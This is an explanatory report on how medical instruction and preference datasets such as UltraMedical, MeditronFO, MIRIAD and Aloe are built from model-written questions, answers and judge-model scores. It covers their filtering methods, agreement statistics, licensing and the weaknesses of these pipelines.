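# Medical instruction and preference datasets built from synthetic model outputs and reward models

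## What these datasets contain and how models are trained on them

Developers use medical instruction and preference datasets to adapt general-purpose language models to clinical work. A language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Instruction datasets contain examples of medical questions with good answers, and preference datasets add comparisons between better and worse answers to the same question. In synthetic versions, other language models write some or all of this material, and a model often decides which answer is better. Some developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score.

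### One question as two records

The formats are easiest to see in an example, and the one below is invented. A woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and has just received an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. As an instruction record, her question might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | I am 68 and take warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. Yesterday a clinic gave me trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a bladder infection. Is it safe to take both? |
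| Completion | Call your prescriber or pharmacist today, before your next dose of the antibiotic. It can make warfarin much stronger and cause bleeding. They may choose another antibiotic or arrange an early clotting test. Do not stop warfarin on your own. Go to an emergency department if you have black stools, a blow to the head or bleeding that does not stop. |

The instruction is the question, case or request, and the completion is a full answer to it. Many datasets split the instruction into a general task ("Answer the question") and an input containing the particular case. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar et al., 2025) describes this triple of instruction, input and output as the usual layout. Exam-style records also include a gold label, the answer that counts as correct, which may come from an examining board or from the model that wrote the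 question.

A preference record keeps the question and adds a competitor:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The same question |
| Chosen completion | The completion above (score: 9 out of 10) |
| Rejected completion | Yes, people often take these two together. Drink plenty of water and finish the whole course, even if you feel better. Mention it to your doctor at your next routine visit. (score: 3 out of 10) |

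The two completions form a preference pair. In synthetic datasets, the scores usually come from a judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade or rank answers. The rejected answer reads smoothly, and most of it would be reasonable advice for a patient who doesn't take warfarin. Seeing why it is dangerous for this patient requires some knowledge of pharmacology.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works on instruction records. The model receives the question and the opening of the completion and assigns a probability to every possible next token; an optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token in the record becomes more probable. *Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024) gives the standard objective for an instruction I, a context C and an output O:

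P(O | C, I) = ∏ₜ P(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, C, I; θ)

Here oₜ is the t-th output token and θ denotes the model's parameters. Training maximises this product by minimising the sum of −log P over the tokens. A token to which the model already assigns a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to that sum, while one at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so unlikely tokens account for most of it. The question's tokens add nothing because the model learns only from the answer tokens, as Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*.

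The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss has no term specific to medicine. SFT trains the model to reproduce the completion, so if the completion named the wrong drug or ten times the correct dose, training would make that error more probable. The wrong word would count no more in the loss than any other token of equal probability.

Preference training instead makes the chosen completion more probable relative to the rejected one, so the model also gets a signal about what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. The other common method uses the pairs to train a reward model, whose scores then guide further training. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues place preference training after SFT and say it is typically used to polish the style of answers, though they used DPO to make their models safer and harder to manipulate.

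Because the training target is relative, the chosen completion need not be good, only score higher than the rejected one. The record also doesn't include the reason for the higher score. In the warfarin pair, the chosen completion is both longer and safer, and the optimiser cannot determine from this pair alone which difference led to the higher score.

### Why builders turned to model-written data

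In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians chose between competing answers and corrected grading criteria drafted by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for 7,034 preference examples. They worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80, or about $2.16 and a little over five minutes per example. *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) cost about $20,000, mainly for calls to GPT-4, and contains about 410,000 instructions, roughly five cents each. About 100,000 of those instructions have preference labels. At the *ClinAlign* rate, physician labels for those 100,000 alone would have cost about $216,000 and taken nearly 9,000 hours. The true gap between physician and model labeling costs is probably wider, since $24 an hour is low for a doctor in many countries and a model had already drafted the *ClinAlign* grading criteria.

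Patients' real consultations are an alternative source, but the American health privacy act (HIPAA) and Europe's data protection regulation (GDPR) restrict their use, and builders must remove names, addresses and other identifying details. Automatic systems cannot remove every piece of protected information, as Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, so large collections of clinical text are hard to share.

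Peng and colleagues trained a model on 82 billion words of de-identified notes from about two million patients at the University of Florida's health system, along with general English text, and used it to generate 20 billion words of synthetic notes. Smaller models trained on 5 billion of those synthetic words did as well as, or better than, a model trained on about 90 billion words of mostly real clinical text. Peng and colleagues suggest that real notes are highly repetitive and that the synthetic ones were more varied. The result is encouraging for synthetic text in general, but the tests covered tasks such as picking out diagnoses and drug names, which are quite different from advising a patient. The generator was also trained on real records, so the privacy problem remained at that earlier stage.

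Privacy was also a reason to build open models. In early 2023 the most capable models were available only through their owners' servers, so a hospital that used one had to send its data there. Han, Adams and colleagues (2023) argued in *MedAlpaca* for open models that a hospital could run on its own machines, and training those models required open data.

Exam questions were the most readily available training data, but good ones are scarce. MedQA, the best-known collection, has 10,178 English questions for training. The corpus that Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) built to train *MeditronFO* has 533,888 records, more than fifty times as many. Exam questions also cover a narrow range of tasks. Training only on four-option vignettes gives a model no examples of summarising a note or explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaCare*,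 blamed this lack of variety for earlier medical models' weakness at following instructions.

In *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) considered generating patient dialogues but decided against it, reasoning that patients describe their symptoms casually and a machine would produce over-specific descriptions with little variety. The warfarin question above has this fault. The patient gives her age, her diagnosis and the full name of a combination antibiotic in two tidy sentences, whereas a real patient might write that the clinic gave her "something for a UTI".

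### From reworded flashcards to physician-edited rubrics

Some of the 2023 medical datasets often described as machine-written consist largely of human material. ChatDoctor was built by training LLaMA, an open model from Meta, first on 52,000 general-purpose machine-written records from Stanford's Alpaca project, to give it basic conversational skill, and then on about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors from a consultation website. MedAlpaca's collection of over 160,000 entries also comes mostly from existing human material. GPT-3.5 reworded medical students' flashcards into questions and answers, and it turned the section headings of WikiDoc, a medical wiki, into questions, with the original paragraphs as answers. Clinical Camel, which *Opportunities and Challenges for ChatGPT and Large Language Models in Biomedicine* (2023) lists among the early models, relied somewhat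 more on machine-written text, using synthetic dialogues made from MedQA questions and clinical review articles.

Language models wrote both the tasks and the answers in AlpaCare's dataset, MedInstruct-52k, starting from 167 seed tasks written by a clinician. In each run, GPT-4 received three seed tasks as examples and produced twelve new ones. A filter removed near-duplicates, and ChatGPT answered the remaining tasks, about 52,000 in total. One clinician then checked 50 of the answers and graded 49 as correct. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of high quality, but the sample is small. The result is compatible with an error rate anywhere from below one percent to about ten percent, and ten percent would mean about 5,000 wrong answers in the training data.

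In 2024, dataset builders began using GPT-4 to judge answers as well as write them. For UltraMedical, GPT-4 scored eight completions to each question, and the builders selected one as the chosen answer and one as the rejected answer. Preference training also became a regular stage in training open medical models that year. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues list their own Aloe Alpha, from April, and Med42-v2, from August, among the models that used it.

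These pipelines depended on a closed teacher model, meaning a closed model that writes the questions or answers used to train another model. Outsiders could inspect GPT-4's output but not the model itself, and they could not count on rerunning the pipeline once OpenAI retired that version. MeditronFO, from May 2026, uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as its teacher, whose weights anyone can download. Its developers also released the code and the output of each step for audit.

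ClinAlign, from February 2026, brought physicians back into the judging. They edited rubrics, which list the criteria a grader uses to check the answer to a particular question. A record therefore includes what a good answer must contain as well as which answer was preferred. This medical supervision did not come with full openness, though, because the model that drafted the rubrics is proprietary.

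Newer methods also reuse old material. Lyu and colleagues took 16,872 further questions from UltraMedical's preference data, including those that UltraMedical had taken from ChatDoctor. Questions that patients typed into a consultation website before 2023 were therefore still being used to develop medical models in 2026.

### The usual tests, and a measure of agreement

MedQA and MedMCQA are two of the three multiple-choice tests that recur throughout this literature. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which takes its questions from real and mock medical licensing exams. Most questions describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the underlying mechanism. The English test set has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing yields 25 percent. The best system of 2020 reached 36.7 percent. *MedMCQA*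 (2022) is much larger, with 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams across 21 subjects. Its test answers are not public, and developers commonly report results on the validation questions instead.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests models on questions about research findings. It uses articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, and removes the conclusion from each abstract. The model must answer yes, no or maybe from the rest. Two annotators labelled 1,000 such items, and 500 of these form the test set. A single human scored 78.0 percent, and always answering "yes" would score 55.2 percent. The project also generated 211,300 items by rule, turning titles that were statements into questions and labelling them "yes" unless the verb was negated. This was an early set of synthetic medical labels,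 and 92.8 percent of them are "yes".

Scores on these tests are easy to compute and compare, but reporting them to a decimal place overstates their precision. On a 500-question test, a score near 78 percent has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Many of the questions have also become easy for models. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested models on *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, and the models, including small ones, averaged 78.4 percent on MedQA. A more serious objection is that choosing a lettered answer tests little of what a clinician does. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues write that such tests miss qualities including communication, awareness of context, avoidance of harm and agreement with guidelines.

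HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades open-ended answers. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. A judge model checks each answer against the criteria for that conversation. For the warfarin question, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to contact the prescriber before the next dose. Developers often report scores separately for a Hard subset of difficult conversations, and a Consensus subset includes only criteria on which physicians agreed. Different papers use different judge models, so their HealthBench scores cannot safely be compared. Warner and colleagues replaced the original GPT-4.1 with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, and the MeditronFO team used Google's Gemma-4-31B.

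Any such judge raises the question of how far it agrees with physicians, and how far physicians agree with each other. Raw percentages mislead here, because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two physicians choose between answers A and B for 100 questions. One picks A 60 times, the other picks it 50 times, and they make the same choice 80 times. By chance, both would pick A in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of cases and both would pick B in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent, so pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Suppose they then mark 100 single answers as safe or unsafe. Each marks 90 as safe, and they again agree on 80. Expected chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa falls to −0.02 / 0.18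 = −0.11, slightly worse than chance, although the raw agreement is the same.

By a common convention, agreement scores from 0.21 to 0.40 count as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate and up to 0.80 as substantial. Pairs of ClinAlign's physicians scored 0.42 to 0.51, and all three physicians agreed on only 55.2 percent of the examples. MeditronFO's main judge model scored 0.583 against clinicians, or 0.715 without ties. Those figures come from 576 comparisons on which the clinicians had already agreed unanimously, so they don't show that the model is a more consistent judge than a doctor. On which answer was safer, the judge's agreement with the clinicians fell to 0.311. The clinicians' agreement with one another on that question was only 0.306, so there was little consensus for a judge model to reproduce.

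## Generating the questions and the answers

Supervised fine-tuning requires good completions to imitate, and a judge model requires competing completions to score, so both depend on a supply of questions. Developers of medical datasets have mostly produced questions in four ways. They prompt a model to write questions similar to sample exam questions, rewrite existing questions to be harder, turn a textbook passage, research paper or guideline into questions, or invent new cases from examples written by clinicians. UltraMedical and MeditronFO use all four methods between them, and their developers have published the prompts.

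### Imitating exam questions and rewriting them

MeditronFO's exam-style questions start from a pool of seven public datasets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and the pan-African collection AfriMed-QA. For each new question, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues drew five examples at random from the pool and put them in a prompt for gpt-oss-120b, which wrote one new question and its answer. The examples were either all multiple-choice or all open-ended, and the new question had to be the same type. The researchers instructed the model to follow the examples' format and difficulty without copying them.

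Drawing new examples for every call adds variety, but the generated questions still resemble exam questions because the model was given little else. Of about 215,000 drafts, 16,131 were multiple-choice questions with no answer options. Removing these and applying later filters left 184,540 questions.

For UltraMedical's MedQA-Evol set, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite MedQA questions to make them harder for AI systems while keeping them reasonable for human experts. The prompt, printed in the *Supplementary Material for UltraMedical*, offers four methods: add a constraint, replace a general concept with a more specific one, make the wrong options more plausible, or require several steps of reasoning. GPT-4 could add only 10 to 20 words, and it had to return the letter of the correct option with the new question. Two rounds of rewriting produced 51,809 questions in total.

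Rewriting a question can make it sound harder without making it more difficult to answer. In one MedQA question, a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant has burning on urination, a normal temperature and no tenderness over the kidneys. The test-taker must choose the best of four drugs, and the answer is nitrofurantoin. A MedQA-Evol question that appears to be a rewrite of it states that the woman has a confirmed urinary tract infection. The test-taker must then identify which condition could develop "as a direct sequela" and is associated with the immunological changes of pregnancy.

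The recorded answer is preterm labor. The rewrite omits the examination findings, leaving nothing to diagnose, and no longer asks for a choice of treatment. A more direct consequence of an untreated bladder infection is a kidney infection, which isn't among the options, although it appears in GPT-4's explanation as the step before preterm labor. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rate difficulty from 1 to 10, and it gave the original "a 7 or 8" and the rewrite a 7.

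### Working from textbooks, papers and guidelines

When a model writes a question from a document, the document supplies facts, so the question and its answer depend less on the model's memory. For UltraMedical's TextBookQA set, GPT-4 received a paragraph from one of 18 textbooks that students use for the American licensing exam, along with three sample questions. It first had to judge whether the paragraph was important enough for an exam and detailed enough to test a strong model. If so, it wrote a question; otherwise it returned an empty record. With 91,684 questions, TextBookQA is UltraMedical's largest source.

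Zheng, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *MIRIAD*, applied the same idea to the research literature on a much larger scale. They split 894,352 medical papers into passages of up to 1,000 tokens and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write questions that a reader could answer from the passage alone. This gave more than 10 million question-answer pairs. Nearly half contained phrases such as "according to the passage", which make no sense without the passage, and removing those pairs left 5,821,948.

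GPT-4 then graded 15,000 of the remaining pairs for factual correctness and medical relevance. Zheng and colleagues trained a smaller model on those grades and used it to filter the rest, producing a stricter version of 4,487,542 pairs. The smaller model caught 81.8 percent of the pairs that GPT-4 had marked as poor, so it would miss nearly one in five even if GPT-4's grades were all correct.

Tying each answer to a paper makes the model less likely to invent facts, but it can't correct a paper that is wrong or out of date. In MIRIAD, 98.4 percent of the source text dates from 1970 to 2021. A faithful summary of a 1975 paper on stomach ulcers would leave out the bacterium that causes many of them, because nobody had identified it yet.

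Zheng and colleagues tested MIRIAD mainly by having a program retrieve relevant entries from it and add them to a model's prompt. On MedMCQA, the open model Mixtral-8x7B answered 53.5 percent of questions correctly without retrieval, 55.9 percent with raw passages from the papers and 59.7 percent with the same amount of text from MIRIAD's question-answer pairs. Rewriting the literature as questions and answers therefore made it more useful to this model. The stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only from 76.8 to 77.2 percent, and with a different retrieval system it did slightly worse than without retrieval. These experiments don't measure how well MIRIAD would work as fine-tuning data.

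MeditronFO's developers used clinical guidelines instead. They put a full guideline in the prompt and asked gpt-oss-120b to write ten multiple-choice patient cases that a reader could answer from that guideline alone. The wrong options had to be common mistakes or steps that the guideline didn't support. They also told the model to explain each answer without mentioning the guideline, which avoids the problem that made MIRIAD lose nearly 5 million pairs. Thirty percent of the guidelines yielded 11 to 13 questions, and 71 guidelines yielded none. The final set has 129,767 questions.

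Those questions come from 14,192 documents. LiGHT Lab's *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), an earlier summary of the project, reported 46,469 guidelines, a figure the later paper supersedes. Some of the documents are guidelines only in a loose sense. Just over half (7,216) come from the drug-information website Drugs.com, compared with 1,656 from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and 223 from the World Health Organization.

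### Imitating clinicians' cases, and asking clinicians about the prompts

MeditronFO's third synthetic set has 24,043 cases modeled on those from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians write short hypothetical cases and compare models' answers to them. The cases are meant to be difficult for models, and some contain a trap. As with the exam questions, gpt-oss-120b saw five examples and wrote one new case, but it wrote only the question and left the answer for a later step. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues took the examples from one portion of the MOOVE cases and reserved another for testing.

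The printed prompt for these cases calls for realism, a clear timeline and details of place and travel. It doesn't mention traps, so the model has to infer the need for them from the five examples. The length and setting of a tricky case may be easier to imitate than the trap itself.

Before generating the final data, the developers showed draft prompts and sample questions to four clinicians and asked them to rewrite the prompts. Together, the clinicians had experience in humanitarian response, infectious disease, primary care, pediatrics, surgery and other fields. For example, they narrowed an instruction to avoid "controversial, outdated, or unproven treatments" because the word "outdated" could backfire in places with few resources.

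An older treatment may be the only one a clinic can obtain. Phenobarbital, for example, is an old epilepsy drug that newer drugs have largely displaced in rich countries, but it is cheap and still widely used elsewhere. A model told to avoid outdated treatments might never write a case in which phenobarbital is the right choice. A student model trained on those cases could learn to recommend a drug the patient can't get.

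The clinicians also had explicit requests for context and the illness's progression added to the prompts. They removed the requirement that questions be evidence-based but kept it for answers, which makes sense because patients often ask about things that have no evidence behind them. Someone who asks whether garlic can replace blood-pressure tablets needs an evidence-based answer, and a dataset without such questions has no examples of how to answer them. The panel's review also led the developers to exclude low-quality guideline sources and remove wording centered on the United States.

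Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues call the review essential, but the size of its effect is unknown because their experiments compare different parts of the corpus and different teachers, not the prompts before and after the review. The final version of the exam-style prompt still includes a request for "standard-of-care protocols". Standards of care differ between a university hospital and a rural clinic, and the model may well default to the hospital's.

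### UltraMedical's ten sources and its difficulty filter

Zhang and colleagues combined seven public datasets with three that they generated themselves. They used GPT-3.5's difficulty ratings to choose which questions to keep from the public datasets.

| Source | Origin of the questions | Before | Kept | Mean difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing exams | 10,200 | 9,300 | 7.35 |
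| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams | 183,000 | 59,000 | 4.73 |
| MedQA-Evol | GPT-4 rewrites of MedQA | 51,800 | 51,800 | 8.07 |
| TextBookQA | GPT-4, from textbook paragraphs | 91,700 | 91,700 | 7.72 |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 211,000 | 88,700 | 7.95 |
| ChatDoctor | Patients on a consultation website | 100,000 | 31,100 | 6.83 |
| MedQuad | US National Institutes of Health websites | 47,000 | 6,000 | 4.54 |
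| MedInstruct-52k | GPT-4, from a clinician's seed tasks | 52,000 | 23,000 | 5.25 |
| Medical-Instruction-120k | Mixed public prompts | 120,000 | 25,000 | 5.36 |
| WikiInstruct | GPT-4, from Wikipedia topics | 23,000 | 23,000 | 8.80 |

Filtering kept about 410,000 of some 890,000 questions. It removed two-thirds of the questions in MedMCQA and almost nine-tenths of those in MedQuad, whose questions average eight words. The developers had already filtered the three sets they built themselves, so those counts did not change. Just over half of the final collection comes from sources that Zhang and colleagues classify as synthetic.

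That share excludes PubMedQA, which UltraMedical counts as non-synthetic. But only 1,000 PubMedQA items have the human labels described earlier, so nearly all of the 88,700 kept here must have been labeled by a simple rule. These rule-labeled items make up more than a fifth of the dataset.

The rating prompt instructed GPT-3.5 to consider the breadth and depth of knowledge required, the number of concepts, the technical terminology and any quantitative or analytical content. It left out whether the question made sense and whether its answer would matter to a patient. These criteria favor a question about an obscure enzyme over one that describes a dangerous drug interaction in everyday words.

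The ratings were also noisy. When GPT-3.5 rated the same questions twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.70, so many questions near a cut-off would have fallen on the other side of it in a second run. Zhang and colleagues describe the ratings as strongly correlated with GPT-4's, but the supplementary material gives that correlation as 0.47, which means one model's ratings account for only about 22 percent of the variation in the other's. GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.20 with question length, so it wasn't simply giving longer questions higher ratings.

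GPT-3.5 seems to have given higher ratings to elaborately worded questions. One TextBookQA item asks which of four structures would not belong in the respiratory part of "a comprehensive regional anatomical analysis of the thorax." The answer is the coronary vessels, which supply the heart. Worded plainly, this would be a question for a school biology class, yet GPT-3.5 rated it 7.

WikiInstruct has the highest mean rating, but its tasks perhaps have the weakest basis. GPT-4 expanded a list of biomedical topics from Wikipedia into subfields and wrote tasks about each subfield without a source text. One task is to evaluate a survival curve for organ transplants, but the record contains no curve. GPT-3.5 rated the task 9. GPT-4 then answered it by describing what such a curve "would show" and discussing what good results would imply. A model trained on this record learns to interpret a graph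 it hasn't seen, when it should ask for the graph.

### Checking answers against the gold label

Once the questions were ready, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write the completions for supervised fine-tuning, even for questions that already had human answers. UltraMedical therefore keeps the questions that patients typed into ChatDoctor's source website, but its fine-tuning completions come from GPT-4, not the doctors who replied.

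For multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) and ended with the fixed phrase "So, the answer is" and a letter. A program rejected the completion if the letter did not match the gold label. GPT-4 then retried the failed questions with a prompt that included worked solutions to other questions, retrieved from the answers already in the database.

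The retry keeps questions that the model can solve with a little guidance, which are likely to be among the more useful ones for training. It also gives the model a second chance to justify a wrong gold label.

A model can choose the correct answer for a bad reason. One MedMCQA question in UltraMedical asks how long-term obstruction of the urethra changes the kidney. The correct answer is atrophy, or wasting, and one of the alternatives is "Hyperophy", evidently a misspelling of hypertrophy, or enlargement. GPT-4 chose atrophy but rejected "Hyperophy" partly because it "is not a recognized medical term". The completion entered the dataset because its answer matched the gold label.

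### What eight attempts can certify

MeditronFO's developers used rejection sampling. For each question with a gold label, the teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, generated up to eight completions. The developers kept one that reached the label and dropped the question if all eight failed. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.7 so that the attempts would differ.

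Eight attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If a model has probability p of choosing the right option on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right with probability p = 0.25 on each attempt. It gets all eight attempts wrong with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, so it passes the filter about 90 percent of the time. With five options, it would still pass 83 percent of the time. A model that chooses evenly between two options, one of them correct, would pass on 99.6 percent of questions. The filter checks only that the completion ends with the right letter, not that the reasoning before it is sound, and that reasoning makes up most of what the student model learns to reproduce.

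If the developers applied a stricter rule that required at least five of the same eight attempts to reach the gold label, a model guessing at random among four options would pass less than 3 percent of the time. This rule would also discard many hard questions that the teacher can solve only occasionally, including some that it solved with sound reasoning.

In practice gpt-oss-120b did much better than guessing, and most of its failures were consistent. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions where each teacher never chose the labelled answer in any attempt. The column for unanimous misses counts the questions where all of gpt-oss-120b's recorded attempts chose the same other option.

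| Question set | Source of the label | Questions | Missed by gpt-oss-120b | Of which unanimous (share of all questions) | Missed by Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | People | 194,496 | 8.4% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Synthetic exam-style | gpt-oss-120b | 180,725 | 7.7% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| From guidelines | gpt-oss-120b | 141,413 | 8.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

When every attempt by the teacher misses the label, either the label or the teacher is wrong. Dropping the question makes sense if the label is wrong, but if the teacher is wrong, it removes a correction that the student model could have used. Both cases probably occur. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from a different developer, missed fewer of the human-labeled questions, so it must have reached the label on at least a third of those that gpt-oss-120b failed. With eight attempts, some of those successes could be luck.

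The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, also supplied the gold labels for the synthetic exam-style questions. It wrote each question, recorded a letter as correct and later produced the answers that had to match it. Passing the filter therefore shows only that the model's answers are consistent with its own label. The check is still useful because it removed the 6.3 percent of these questions on which none of the model's later answers matched the recorded letter.

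Having the generator answer its own questions repeatedly can't remove an error it makes consistently. If gpt-oss-120b consistently misclassifies a drug as safe in pregnancy, it can write a question based on that error, label the wrong option as correct and then confirm the label eight times. Qwen3.8-27B offers a partial outside check. It reached the generator's label on about 93 percent of the exam-style questions, but it also had eight attempts, and two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

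Labels for the guideline questions are better supported, because gpt-oss-120b had the guideline in its prompt when it wrote them. The filter has a different drawback here, which is that it tends to remove the questions that would teach a student something new. A teacher answering without the guideline will tend to miss the label where the guideline differs from what the teacher learned in training.

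Open-ended questions have no answer letter to check against, so the developers kept the teacher's answers without this test. These questions are the closest to what patients and clinicians ask, but their answers get the least checking at this stage. They include all of the cases modeled on MOOVE and about 35,000 questions from the public and exam-style sets, for a total of roughly 59,000 records, or 11 percent of the training corpus. In UltraMedical, open-ended questions make up about 27 percent.

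### Verifiable problems, and answers written backward

Changing the question can make luck less important. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model from December 2024 whose developers trained it to reason on 40,000 verifiable problems, meaning ones with a final answer that can be checked. If the answer is a diagnosis in words instead of one of four letters, a blind guess has almost no chance of being right. But the answer is also harder to check, because recognizing that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same takes something more capable than a program that compares two letters. The check also covers only the conclusion, not the steps before it.

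For their Aloe models, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues instead gave the teacher model the correct answer in advance. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to turn bare exam answers into 419,938 long explanations. For a MedQA question, the model received the correct option and an existing explanation. It summarized the question, discussed each option in turn and ended with a final choice. The 6,600 questions from Spanish healthcare exams had no existing explanations, so the model received only the correct option. If its answer ended with a different option, the developers regenerated it until the two matched.

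This method keeps every question, including those the teacher couldn't have solved. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues argue that supplying the correct answer makes the text more factual. That is plausible when the label is right and comes with a human explanation, since the model then mainly has to expand on that explanation.

When a label is wrong, giving it to the teacher model works worse than rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the teacher answers without the label and will often disagree with a wrong one, so the question is dropped. A teacher given the label will usually produce an argument for it, so checking that its answer matches tests little more than whether it followed instructions. The explanation also defends a conclusion supplied in advance, whereas a clinician has to reach one from the symptoms.

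Half of Aloe's explanations (210,257) are for PubMedQA questions that were labeled by rule, and nearly all of those labels are "yes". The teacher model received the abstract and the paper's conclusion as evidence, along with a label that determined how to interpret them. A student model trained on these explanations will get very few examples of research that fails to support a claim.

### From closed teachers to open ones

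UltraMedical and MIRIAD both used OpenAI's proprietary models, which came with conditions. The UltraMedical developers don't permit commercial use of the data derived from GPT models. MIRIAD's license is less clear. Zheng and colleagues released it under an open-data license that allows commercial use, but they also made it subject to OpenAI's terms "to the extent that they may be applicable" and restricted its intended use to research and education. A hospital or company wanting to train a model on MIRIAD would have to work out for itself what these terms allow.

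The Apache 2.0 license for gpt-oss-120b permits commercial use and modification, and MeditronFO's developers released their guideline questions under the same license. But many of the guidelines' own licenses forbid redistribution, so the developers published a list of sources and the code for downloading them instead of the documents. The web pages may have changed by the time someone else downloads them. Aloe's developers also used an open-weight teacher, but they released their models and data for research only. Their training mix contains about 225,000 older samples written by GPT-4 or ChatGPT.

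Cost matters more when a pipeline samples repeatedly. Eight attempts at each of MeditronFO's 516,634 multiple-choice questions could require up to 4.1 million completions. A proprietary service charges for each one, while a group with its own computers can run an open-weight model as often as its hardware allows. Fixed weights also make generation repeatable, apart from small differences caused by how the software batches requests.

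OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the teacher model, but not its training data. An auditor can therefore trace a wrong dose in MeditronFO's corpus to the teacher's answer, but no further. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues make a similar complaint about medical models built on base models whose training data is undisclosed. For future work, they suggest fully open self-distillation, in which a fully open model would learn from its own filtered answers.

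Because the questions and code were available, the developers could also change the teacher model while keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. They had Qwen3.8-27B answer the same questions, then trained two sizes of Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, on each teacher's answers. Qwen's answers were longer, and training on them took 68 percent more steps.

Judging by the Apertus models trained on their answers, any difference in medical knowledge between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen is small, even though gpt-oss-120b has more than four times as many parameters. When the developers first trained the larger Apertus model, the version trained on gpt-oss-120b's answers averaged 1.86 points higher across four multiple-choice medical exams, while the version trained on Qwen's scored 1.2 points higher on HealthBench. When they trained each version a second time, the gaps shrank to about 0.8 points on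 the exams and 0.4 on HealthBench. For the smaller Apertus model, the exam averages were practically identical.

The choice of teacher made a clearer difference to instruction following. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit requests such as a word limit, the larger Apertus model scored 63.4 before medical training. Its score fell to 42.9 after training on gpt-oss-120b's answers and to 49.7 after training on Qwen's, and the second runs showed a similar gap. The smaller model's score fell from 70.1 to 38.6 with gpt-oss-120b and to 49.5 with Qwen. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the teacher's answering style. They recommend gpt-oss-120b when medical benchmark scores matter most and Qwen when instruction following matters most.

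## Turning scored answers into preference pairs

Builders of preference data usually have several models answer each question and a judge model score the answers, then apply a rule to convert the scores into pairs. The rule affects which model's style appears most often among the preferred answers.

### Eight models and one judge

For UltraMedical, Zhang and colleagues took about 100,000 of the instructions that GPT-3.5 had rated most difficult and collected eight completions for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo each produced one. Five came from open-weight models: two sizes of Llama 3, two of Mixtral, and Qwen1.5-72B. The eighth came from a small model the team had already fine-tuned on UltraMedical.

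A mixed pool like this contains answers of widely varying quality, including some better than the student model could write and some with mistakes for it to avoid. It also ties quality to style, because if GPT-4's answers are usually the best, the preferred answers will usually have its headings, phrasing and typical length.

The judge was the newest version of GPT-4 at the time. It received the question and all eight answers in one prompt, along with the correct answer for some questions, mainly multiple-choice ones. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 and then ranked them, including those with equal scores. Judging each pair of answers separately would have taken 28 calls per question instead of one.

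The scoring scale mixes medical quality with tone. An answer that scores 3 "may not adopt an AI Assistant's typical scientific voice" and may resemble a health blog. An answer that scores 4 is "clearly from an AI Assistant", and one that scores 5 is scientifically accurate and "impeccably written". A pharmacist's blunt advice to the woman taking warfarin could therefore lose a point for its tone. The scale does not include harm to the patient, and the prompt has no instruction to deduct more for a dangerous omission.

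### From 28 pairs to one

Eight completions form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so 100,000 instructions give about 2.8 million. Zhang and colleagues dropped every pair with equal scores and trained a reward model on the remaining 1.8 million or so. That is about 18 pairs per instruction, so on average about ten of the 28 were ties. Scoring eight answers on a five-point scale produces at least three ties, but for the average to reach ten, GPT-4 must have given many of the answers the same score.

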